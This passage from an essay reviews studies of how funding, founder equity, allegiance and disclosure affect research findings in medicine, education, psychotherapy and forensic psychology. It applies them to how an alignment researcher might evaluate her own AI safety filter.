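Companies often avoid testing their drug against a competitor's. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo comparison can be accurate, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between two drugs.

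The type of comparison may also account for part of the gap between sponsors. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 67% of the others. The figures were 85% and 71% among trials with an active comparator, and 89% and 80% among those with a placebo or no comparator. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

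The other route is publication. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including those that failed. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was also about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

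The 22 missing trials account for about half of the gap between 51% and 94%, and readers could not have discovered them by reading the published papers closely. The 11 trials published in a misleading form account for the rest. If the journals had reported those 11 as the FDA judged them, 73% of the published trials would have been positive.

It is a separate question how much of this comes from investigators with conflicts of interest. Sismondo argues that discussions of such conflicts usually overlook how the industry works. He says that companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, and that the academics named on the papers have limited chances to contribute. In his account, the companies have no conflict in the ordinary sense because they are pursuing their own interests. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing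 trial protocols, likewise states that the sponsoring company controls most industry-initiated trials, often by contract.

If the funder's control is what matters, results should be more favourable where the funder has more control. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* found that results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder held the data and publication rights, and in 63% where it did not. With 82 trials in all, the difference could be due to chance.

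### Do companies just back better drugs?

The main objection to the Cochrane figure is confounding, because the two groups of trials differ in more than who paid. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only after earlier tests have gone well, while a public funder may prefer questions that are still open. Company trials would then succeed more often even without bias. Accurate studies of company-backed alignment methods could look better than studies of other methods for the same reason.

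Sismondo replies that company funding must be what biases results, because nobody has reason to think other funding skews them in a consistent direction. That would follow if company-funded trials and other trials had tested the same drugs, but they usually hadn't. Statistical adjustment doesn't settle the matter either, because Ahn and colleagues could adjust for a trial's size and phase but not for how promising the drug looked when somebody decided to give the investigator a consulting contract.

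A better reply is to compare trials of the same treatment for the same condition. A meta-analysis collects such trials, so researchers can check whether the company-funded ones found larger benefits than the others. They express the result as a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose 20% of patients on a placebo have a heart attack, and independent trials find that a drug multiplies the odds by 0.70, which lowers the rate to 14.9%. If company-funded trials of the same drug find 0.63, the rate falls to 13.6%. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90, and a value below 1 means the company-funded trials found more benefit.

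*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is consistent with funding making no difference. But the eight studies did not all measure the same thing. Those that considered only whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06, if anything the opposite of what critics would expect. Those that considered whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this split in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern found afterwards, though they still call for confirmation.

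The same group has assembled a larger database, COMFIT, with 4,936 trials. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding in a conference abstract, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. This ratio comes from a single source study with about a fifth of the trials, and it fits poorly with the review's 1.06. Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO expected the main results in 2026. In cardiovascular medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, which left few for comparison.

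An exaggeration of about 10% could explain all of Cochrane's 27% gap, because a favourable result usually means crossing a threshold. For example, a trial might have a 60% chance of reaching statistical significance when the measured odds ratio is 0.70 on average. If that average shifts to 0.63 and the trial stays the same size, the chance rises to about 82%, which is a risk ratio of 1.36. This arithmetic doesn't show that exaggeration actually causes the gap.

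Comparing like with like reduces confounding but also hides some of the bias. If a company tests its drug only against placebo and never against a good rival, those trials end up in a meta-analysis of placebo comparisons, where they may look no different from anyone else's. These comparisons also miss questions that nobody funds. The ratios near 1 are good evidence that company money doesn't inflate every measurement by much, but they are weak evidence about whether companies choose convenient things to measure. The circular results in schizophrenia are better evidence of that.

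### From drug trials to alignment research

The finding about control applies most naturally to alignment research. When a professor tests her own company's filter, she personally has the kind of influence that the 2023 review associated with exaggerated effects. Research by a university laboratory with an unrestricted grant from a company that never sees the draft looks more like the trials in which funding alone made no visible difference.

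Checklists probably won't reliably reveal bias in alignment papers either. If company trials score as well as others on randomisation and better on blinding, an alignment paper with released code, error bars and a held-out test set could still rest on a weak baseline or a convenient benchmark.

Medical trials are subject to controls that alignment research mostly lacks. Researchers had registered 94% of the trials in Ahn's sample in a public database, and they normally name a drug trial's main outcome in advance. Turner's count was possible only because a regulator held the unpublished trials. Alignment research has no comparable archive, so nobody knows how many evaluations of safety filters went unpublished. Because the medical figures come from a field with these controls, there is reason to expect more bias in alignment research. A reason to expect less is that rivals can repeat some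 alignment experiments in full within a week, which is rarely possible with drug studies.

The way of counting would also need to change for alignment papers. A drug trial can plainly fail, as 59 of Ahn's 195 did, but a paper that introduces an alignment method seldom reports that the method lost. The share of favourable papers would be close to 100% with or without founder equity, so it could not show whether equity affects results. A more useful study would follow the meta-analysis approach and compare the margins that founders and people without a stake report for the same method, against the same baseline and on the same benchmark.

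Alignment papers may also be less like clinical trials than like laboratory science, where small teams try many things and publish what works. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effects of industry funding in laboratory science than in clinical trials.

The medical studies recorded whether investigators had a stake but not how large it was. An employee with a few thousand dollars of stock in a large drug company and a founder with 8% of a startup would both count as shareholders. One trial would barely change the value of the employee's stock but might determine the value of the founder's. The odds ratio of 3.53 therefore can't show how much more biased a founder's judgement might be, or whether it is biased at all.

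## Studies of inventors who test their own methods

In most drug trials, the chemist who discovered the drug, the doctors who test it and the company that sells it are different parties. In alignment research, one person may invent a method, choose the tests and write the paper, as the hypothetical professor did with her safety filter. Psychologists who design assessment tools, educators who write teaching programmes and therapists who develop treatments often do the same. Studies of their results may therefore be a better guide to alignment research than the medical meta-analyses.

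### Tools for predicting violence

Courts and psychiatric hospitals use risk assessment tools to judge who is likely to become violent. An assessor scores a prisoner or patient on a list of factors and places the person in a low, moderate or high risk group. A tool's designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and their careers also benefit if it predicts well.

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared designers' studies of their own tools with independent studies. The comparison covered nine widely used tools and 104 samples totaling about 30,000 people. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies (95% confidence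 interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool flags half of the people who don't offend, it flags 75% of those who do at a ratio of 3.08, and 86% at a ratio of 6.22.

The gap is large, but it comes from only 12 designer samples. The main analysis counted people at moderate risk as flagged. When Singh and colleagues grouped them with the low-risk people instead, they found no clear effect. Adjusting for the type of offence and the age and ethnic make-up of the samples left a borderline result (p = 0.08).

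The two groups of studies also covered different tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 37 tested one of three tools for which there were no designer samples. The most common of these, the Psychopathy Checklist, began as a measure of personality, not as a way to predict violence, so it may predict less well. This difference in tools could explain some of the gap. However, designers did better both with tools that add up a fixed score (5.38 against 2.56) and with tools that guide an assessor's judgement (8.60 against 5.07), although neither gap was statistically significant by itself.

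The finding on disclosure is much firmer. Twenty-five studies had a designer or translator of the tool among their authors, and none included a statement disclosing this. Six of the 16 journals involved asked for such statements in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have submitted a statement that the journal left out.

### Teaching programmes

Education has better data for comparing inventors with outsiders, because both have sometimes tested the same product. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) made this comparison using the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of studies that schools can consult before they buy a teaching programme. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found that studies run or paid for by a programme's developer reported effects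 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programme. If independent researchers found that a reading programme raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 58th percentile, the developer's study would typically find 0.34, enough to move the pupil to the 63rd.

This comparison avoids much of the reverse-causation problem, since a programme is equally good whoever tests it, but it relies on few programmes. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described a 2019 draft that covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, with only 18 programmes having both kinds. In that draft, the gap within those 18 was 80%.

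Unpublished results probably explain part of the gap. An independent researcher usually has a grant from a government or foundation that expects a report even when the programme fails, while a developer who paid for the study can choose not to publish it. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold results more often, and Wolf suggested to The Hechinger Report that they may label a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished.

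Other choices are easy to miss in a study's details. One developer study dropped some pupils from the programme group after random assignment. If the dropped pupils are the weak readers, and the comparison group keeps its own, the programme will look effective even if it does nothing.

Developers also tend to write their own tests. Cheung and Slavin analysed 645 education studies and found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). Effects were also about twice as large in published studies as in unpublished ones. EdCentral describes a more recent analysis by Wolf and Harbatkin of 373 studies from the Clearinghouse. Effects were again larger on tests made by a programme's developer or by the researchers than on tests made by others,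 and differences in study quality or in how faithfully teachers delivered the programme did not seem to be the reason.

In the newest meta-analysis, *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) investigated why studies find larger effects on tests developed by the researchers themselves. They obtained pupils' answers to individual questions in 32 randomised trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on researchers' own tests than on independently developed ones. One possible reason is that researchers' tests contain a few questions that match the lessons very closely, so pupils improve a lot on those questions and little on the rest. This uneven improvement accounted for only about 15% of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained.

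A test written by a method's own developer can be a good one. A standard reading exam may miss the skill that a programme teaches, and a standard set of attacks may miss the threat that a new filter is meant to stop. But an alignment researcher who introduces a method and a benchmark in the same paper is in the same position as these developers. The education results suggest discounting the advantage she reports until someone has run the method on a benchmark she did not write.

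### Therapists who believe in their therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have studied researcher allegiance, a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is better than others, which need not involve money. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses of the link between allegiance and results. The average correlation was 0.26, a moderate effect in this field, which means allegiance was associated with about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

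Allegiance might predict results only because therapists believe in the therapies that work. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* by looking only at therapies that appear to be equally good. They took 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If allegiance merely tracked real differences, it should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12% of their variation. This is 12% of a small amount, because the results did not vary much. It is still good evidence that differences in how well the therapies work do not fully explain the link between allegiance and results.

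An earlier meta-analysis from the same group, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), offers a possible explanation. Across 79 comparisons, allegiance mattered more in studies with weak methods. Differences in how well conceived the two treatments were explained part of its effect, which suggests that researchers had compared their preferred treatment with a poor version of the alternative.

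Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, used a method similar to that of the medical studies of commercial funding. They took 240 trials from 30 Cochrane reviews and compared those with and without a researcher who had an allegiance to the therapy. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.31 (interval 1.03 to 1.66), where a figure above 1 means that trials with such a researcher found more benefit. The ratio rose to 2.39 when a researcher had both developed the therapy and supervised the therapists who delivered it, but the interval was very wide (1.15 to 4.99). For cognitive behavioural therapy, which made up most of the data, the ratio was only 1.07, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps so many independent groups have practised and tested this therapy that its inventors no longer get much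 better results than others do, but the study can't show this.

The people who review this evidence have allegiances too. Munder and colleagues found in 2013 that the size of the correlation depended on whether the reviewers believed that allegiance causes bias. Before Singh's review of violence risk tools, two others had concluded that designers' studies gave about the same results as anyone else's. Co-authors of two of the tools wrote one review, and tool designers supervised the other, a master's thesis. Singh and colleagues reported statistical weaknesses in both. A reader who distrusts inventors' studies of their own methods has some reason to distrust reviews of those studies too, including reviews that found bias, though a reviewer's allegiance doesn't by itself make a conclusion wrong.

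### The cynical view and the high fidelity view

Trials of crime prevention programmes show the same pattern as the other fields, and criminologists have named the two main explanations. The "cynical" view is that developers bias their studies, knowingly or not. The "high fidelity" view is that their studies are accurate, and a programme works better when its developer is there to make sure staff carry it out properly.

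Eisner (2009) argued in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* that nobody could yet rule out the cynical view. He compared developers' trials of four programmes with independent trials, which found much smaller effects. Independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for pupils at high risk of drug use, found that it increased harmful behaviour. The harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely, which is the opposite of what the high fidelity view predicts. Independent evaluators of Project ALERT, which aims to prevent drug use among schoolchildren, first found no effect. They later found that it reduced smoking and marijuana use in groups with more conscientious and sociable leaders, which fits the high fidelity view quite well.

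The criminologists Sherman and Strang replied in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (2009) that the cynical view could apply to outsiders as well. They suggested that an independent evaluator may want the "scalp" of a popular programme, or may expect a negative result to attract more attention. They cited a famous experiment in Kansas City that reported no effect of police patrols on crime. It covered only 15 patrol beats, too few to detect even substantial effects on particular crimes, and a later trial with 110 crime hot spots did find an effect. The same temptation exists in AI security, where a researcher can build a reputation by breaking a well-known defence.

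Sherman and Strang also offered a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. Independent evaluators found more benefit in eight trials than the developers had found in four others. But Sherman, one of the developers, read a draft of the evaluators' report on seven of the eight trials and recommended counting how often people reoffended instead of whether they did. The evaluators added that analysis, and it showed 27% fewer reconvictions. The suggestion may have been a good one, but it makes the evaluation less independent. Such involvement would not normally appear in a published report, and Sherman and Strang doubt that reviewers can reliably sort studies into "developer" and "independent".

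If developers get better results because they deliver the programme better, their advantage should shrink once somebody checks delivery in every study, but it should remain when outsiders choose the outcome measure. If the better results come from bias, the advantage should shrink when outsiders choose the measure and report everything, even if the developer still runs the programme.

The existing evidence partly supports both the high fidelity view and the cynical view. Dragioti and colleagues found a significant allegiance effect only in trials where nobody had checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended, as the high fidelity view predicts. But careful researchers may be more likely to run such checks, so this result also fits the cynical view. In the violence studies, differences in assessors' training did not explain the designers' advantage, but training was reported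 for only about a third of the samples. Unpublished trials and the larger effects on tests that researchers made themselves are harder to explain by better delivery.

### A safety filter in the hands of strangers

For an alignment method, researchers could run the deciding experiment directly. Suppose the professor reports that her filter stops 95% of attacks. A group of strangers then sets up the filter from her published instructions, writes new attacks and measures 85%. The ten-point drop could mean that she exaggerated or that they set it up badly. To find out, they ask her to set up the filter herself, without seeing the new attacks, and score it again. These are made-up results for the two extremes:

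| Who sets up the filter | Who chooses and scores the attacks | If delivery explains the gap | If testing choices explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Professor | 95% | 95% |
| Professor | Strangers | 94% | 86% |
| Strangers | Strangers | 85% | 85% |

Outside testers should also run a rival filter on the same attacks, because their attacks may be harder than the inventor's. If both filters score nine points lower than before, her claim that her filter is better still holds. If her original score was the best of ten variants, about three points of any drop would reflect luck in that original score.

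How well the high fidelity view applies depends on the kind of method. A filter released as code with a fixed threshold works the same way on any computer, so a stranger can't deliver it badly the way a tired therapist can deliver a therapy badly. A training method depends more on skill, since somebody has to pick the data, set the strength of each change to the model and decide when to stop. Jørgensen and Hansen's better results with sparse autoencoders came partly from such choices. An inventor may have years of knowledge about making these choices that never made it into the paper.

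Whichever view is right, a customer who has to install the filter alone will get about 85%, as the strangers did. The distinction matters more for a company that installs and maintains the filter for its clients, because the inventor's skill is part of what it sells. It also matters for judging the professor, who has done nothing wrong if the filter does stop 94% of attacks when she sets it up.

### Money or attachment

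None of these studies isolates the effect of money. Designers of violence risk tools stand to gain both income and reputation, and Singh and colleagues could not separate the two. The education studies mostly concern products for sale, but Wolf's explanation to The Hechinger Report was that developers "are proud of their products". In crime prevention, Sherman and Strang judged that a minority of the programmes tested earn licence fees, so most developers there have no product income to protect.

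The psychotherapy results come closest to showing how attachment to a method affects findings when the researcher holds no shares in a company. Dragioti and colleagues classify allegiance as a non-financial conflict of interest, and their ratio of 1.31 is higher than the ratio for drug trials in which the funder probably had influence, which is about 1.14 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the interval around 1.31 includes 1.14, and because patients and therapists know which therapy they are using, whereas many drug trials are blinded. Some therapists with an allegiance also earn money from books and training courses, which the reviewers would have missed because they inferred allegiance from what researchers wrote and did in their studies.

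An alignment researcher with no shares in a company would probably still overrate her own method by a fair amount. If so, making founders sell their shares would remove only part of the bias, while having outsiders test the method would address both financial interest and pride. It would also be a mistake to attribute the whole gap between founders' results and independent results to equity, since inventors who never started a company would probably show a gap too.

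Researchers could estimate how equity affects inventors' tests of their own methods by comparing inventors who own shares in a company selling their method with inventors who gave a comparable method away. For each group, they would measure the gap between the inventors' results and outsiders' results for the same methods, then compare the two gaps. The estimate would be imperfect because people who start companies may already be more confident in their ideas. Alignment research would be a good field for such a study, since many of its methods are free to download and some have companies behind them.

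## Experiments on paid judgement and on disclosure

The comparisons of trials, teaching programmes and therapies all involve people who already had a stake, and who may have differed from everyone else before they acquired it. Random assignment removes this problem. If an experimenter gives shares in a filter company to 50 of 100 researchers at random, the two groups will on average be equally skilled and confident beforehand, and all can test the same filter. A later difference too large to be due to chance must then come from the shares.

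In the experiments described here, psychologists and economists randomly assigned people to one side of a legal dispute, or varied whether advisers, readers and reviewers dealt with a disclosed conflict of interest. None of the experiments gave anyone company shares.

### Experts hired by one side

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders on two risk assessment tools, the Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99. The experts first attended a free workshop on both tools. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they came back three weeks later and a lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. Each expert then scored three or four files for $100 each, and everyone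 had the same three main files. The legal case was invented, and only four people guessed the truth.

Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. On the Psychopathy Checklist, which runs from 0 to 40, the average gap was about three points. In 29% of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert. Ordinary disagreement between scorers should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairings.

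Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Those who did seem not to have noticed it. Even after Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores, the experts thought other people were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

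Experts received the same fee whatever score they gave, so the bias arose without any payment for a favourable result. A short briefing and a sense of whose side they were on were enough to produce it, perhaps helped by the hope of more work. The experiment had no neutral group, so it measured the gap between the two sides' scores, not how far either side was from an unbiased score. If both sides shifted equally, each shifted by about a point and a half. This smaller figure is the relevant one for the professor with the safety filter, because she is better compared with a neutral tester than with someone working for a rival.

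Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* points out that the gap was narrower on the Static-99, which requires less subjective judgement. In a test of a safety filter, counting blocked requests also requires less judgement than deciding whether a half-helpful answer counts as harmful or which attacks are realistic, decisions that are more like scoring someone's personality.

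Bias can also affect what experts emphasise more than how they rate the evidence. McAuliff and Arter asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a child for one side or the other. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the experts planned testimony that favoured the side hiring them when the interview was reasonably sound, but not when the interviewer had asked grossly leading questions. The hiring side made no significant difference to their ratings of the interview's quality or the child's accuracy. An alignment paper's abstract could likewise be slanted even if its tables are accurate.

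Results with students are less consistent. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations is not Eliminated by Two-Sided Instructions* (Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) found the bias in three experiments with 143, 139 and 123 participants. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims’ statements* (2023) used much the same material with 205 students and found none. That experiment took place online, nearly half of those who started dropped out, and many of the students did not register which side had hired them. They also lived in the Netherlands and Belgium, where courts are less adversarial. The null result is weak evidence against Murrie's finding, which came from professionals who believed the work was real, but it suggests that just naming a client does not always produce the bias.

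### Sincere predictions from people with a stake

A forensic expert might change a score to please a client without believing the new score is right. Economists have tested whether having a stake in an outcome also changes what people believe. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) divided 98 business students into pairs and randomly assigned one student in each pair to play a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident and the other to play the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages about the case. They then wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and predicted what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. Accurate predictions earned money or course credit, so students had an incentive not to exaggerate their predictions.

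In 26 ordinary pairs, the motorcyclists predicted an award that was on average $21,783 higher than the drivers predicted, a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap was $4,676, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle within half an hour, compared with 35% of the ordinary pairs.

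Warning people about the bias did not help. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about it in earlier experiments, the participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to consider themselves immune. A training course on conflicts of interest for founders may therefore do little by itself.

Writing down weaknesses looks more promising but is not dependable. Sauerland and colleagues asked their students to look for points both for and against the witness's reliability, and the bias remained. Babcock's students had to argue only against themselves, which may be an important difference. An alignment researcher could do the same by writing down how her filter might fail before she tests it. A limitations section written after the results comes too late to influence which attacks she chooses.

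In another experiment from the same group, published in 1995 with Colin Camerer, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others only afterwards. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, gives the reasoning that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Participants who knew their side first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis put most of the weight on there being no effect. They still judged the replication successful, which seems generous, although they also found that participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour and that this accounted for the lower settlement rate.

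In alignment research, it would be easy to have people judge answers before they learn which filter produced them. A colleague could label the outputs of the professor's filter and the rival's filter as A and B, and reveal which was which only after the judging was done. This would not help with the choice of attacks, because the professor chooses them knowing what her own filter does well.

### From ten dollars to founder shares

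The participants in the 1995 experiment bargained over $10, and Murrie's experts earned about $400 each, while the hypothetical professor stands to gain $2.4 million. The experiments don't show how bias grows with the sum at stake, so they don't establish that her bias must be far greater. The pay of Murrie's experts didn't even depend on the scores they gave. If most of the effect comes from being on a side, an extra million dollars might add little to it.

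Her situation differs in other ways, some of which should reduce bias. She has months instead of an afternoon, co-authors who may object, and a reputation that a failed replication could damage. But the experiments mostly measured a single judgement made after a short briefing, while she makes dozens over years of working for the company's success, and small biases in the same direction can add up. The experiments also assigned stakes at random, so they measure how a stake affects people who happen to receive one. Founders chose theirs, and they may be more or less susceptible than the average researcher.

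The experiments therefore show only that having a side can cause competent people to read the same evidence differently, without being dishonest or noticing it. They do not measure how many points a founder's stake adds to a benchmark score.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the most common response to conflicts of interest. It could work by making authors more careful or by making readers more sceptical. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When advisers had to disclose this incentive, their advice became more biased, and the people they advised lowered their estimates by too little to make up for it.

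A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the professor's filter stops 85% of attacks. Without a disclosure, she reports 90% and readers believe her, so their estimate is five points too high. With a disclosure, she reports 95% and readers, now more sceptical, take off three points. Their estimate is then 92%, which is seven points too high.

Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why an adviser might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, as an adviser who expects people to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, where an adviser who has warned people feels entitled to push harder. The same three researchers investigated both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

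In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used jars of coins but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They too warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge more favourable results from other laboratories, where feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, so he had an allegiance too. But if the reply is right, the favourable experiments are a poor guide to alignment research, where biased authors usually believe what they write.

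The coin-jar experiment is also a poor guide to how researchers behave. An adviser can name any number, but a researcher's claims are limited by data and often by code that others can run. To exaggerate further, researchers would have to choose a weaker baseline or an easier benchmark, and they have usually made those choices by the time they fill in a disclosure form. Moral licensing seems most likely to affect the abstract and conclusions, which they can rewrite until the last day. Disclosure could also have the opposite effect, because researchers who know they will have to disclose may tone down their claims or avoid the conflict altogether.

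### Doctors who read a funding statement

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether disclosure changes what readers think of research. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, each doctor read three abstracts of trials of imaginary drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied each trial's quality and funding statement. Some abstracts had no statement, others named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, and others named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

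The doctors distinguished good trials from bad ones. But when quality was the same, they considered the company-funded trials less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials. The company version combined corporate funding with a personal tie, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the doctors more sceptical.

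An accompanying editorial objected that doctors should judge a trial by its data. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives a reason the doctors may have been right. Readers can't see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting, so if these are more common in company-funded work, it makes sense to trust that work less even when the visible methods are identical. How much less is unclear. The drugs did not exist, so there was no true effect to show whether the doctors had discounted too much, whereas a guess about a jar of coins can be checked against the actual amount.

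The experiment probably overstates how sceptical doctors are in practice. The participants knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). They also saw several funding statements in a row, which made the difference between them hard to miss, and doctors know they are supposed to distrust industry.

Other experiments with doctors found that disclosure had little or no effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, statements about funding or conflicts had no demonstrable large effect on confidence in the conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant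 they considered the trial, although they expressed distrust of the industry when asked. They were more critical when the result was positive. Psychiatrists with more research experience gave the trial less credit, and those who received drug company representatives gave it more, so people who have ties themselves may read a disclosure differently.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) is the best test of how disclosure affects expert readers. It reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018, with 1,480 real manuscripts and 838 reviewers. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' full disclosures and others did not, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same paper. Reviewers scored each manuscript's overall desirability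 for publication from 1 to 5.

| Manuscripts | Saw disclosures | Did not | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 with reviews of both kinds | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 319 with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 569 without one | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| 115 with company funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

Disclosing a conflict did not lower reviewers' scores. If anything, conflicted papers scored slightly higher when reviewers knew about the conflict. The journal's editors had said that a difference of 0.4 points would typically change their decision, and the interval for conflicted papers excludes a penalty of even 0.1. The estimate for company funding is less precise, but its interval also excludes a penalty of 0.4.

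Of the reviewers who received the disclosure and answered a follow-up survey, 78% remembered seeing it. Reviewers also said that conflicts matter and that they could correct for them. Of the 221 reviewers asked whether the disclosure had affected their written comments, 81% answered "not at all". John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure. A reviewer could recommend rejection, examine the methods more closely or ask for a statistician, and there is no agreed rule.

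A more charitable reading is that the reviewers saw little to correct. The form asked about all kinds of support, and more of the conflicted manuscripts declared government funding (27%), which a reviewer can sensibly ignore, than company funding (22%). Reviewers of the conflicted papers tended to disagree that the authors had significant conflicts, with an average rating of 2.1 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The trial was too small to show how reviewers treat different types of tie, and it has no separate result for authors who own shares in a company that sells what they tested. Reviewers might take such shareholdings more seriously.

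### One line in an alignment paper

Suppose the professor's paper reports that her filter stops ten percentage points more attacks than a rival's, and ends with the line "One author holds equity in a company that sells AI security products." Readers who respond as the journal's reviewers did will still believe in a ten-point lead. Readers who respond like Kesselheim's doctors will believe in a smaller one, and a few may dismiss the paper. None of them can work out from the disclosure how much to discount the result. In Wolf and colleagues' comparison of teaching programmes, developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times those in independent studies. If her result is inflated by the same factor, the lead is about six points. If she ran a fair test, the lead is ten, and a reader who dismissed it would be further from the truth than one who believed in ten points when the lead was six.

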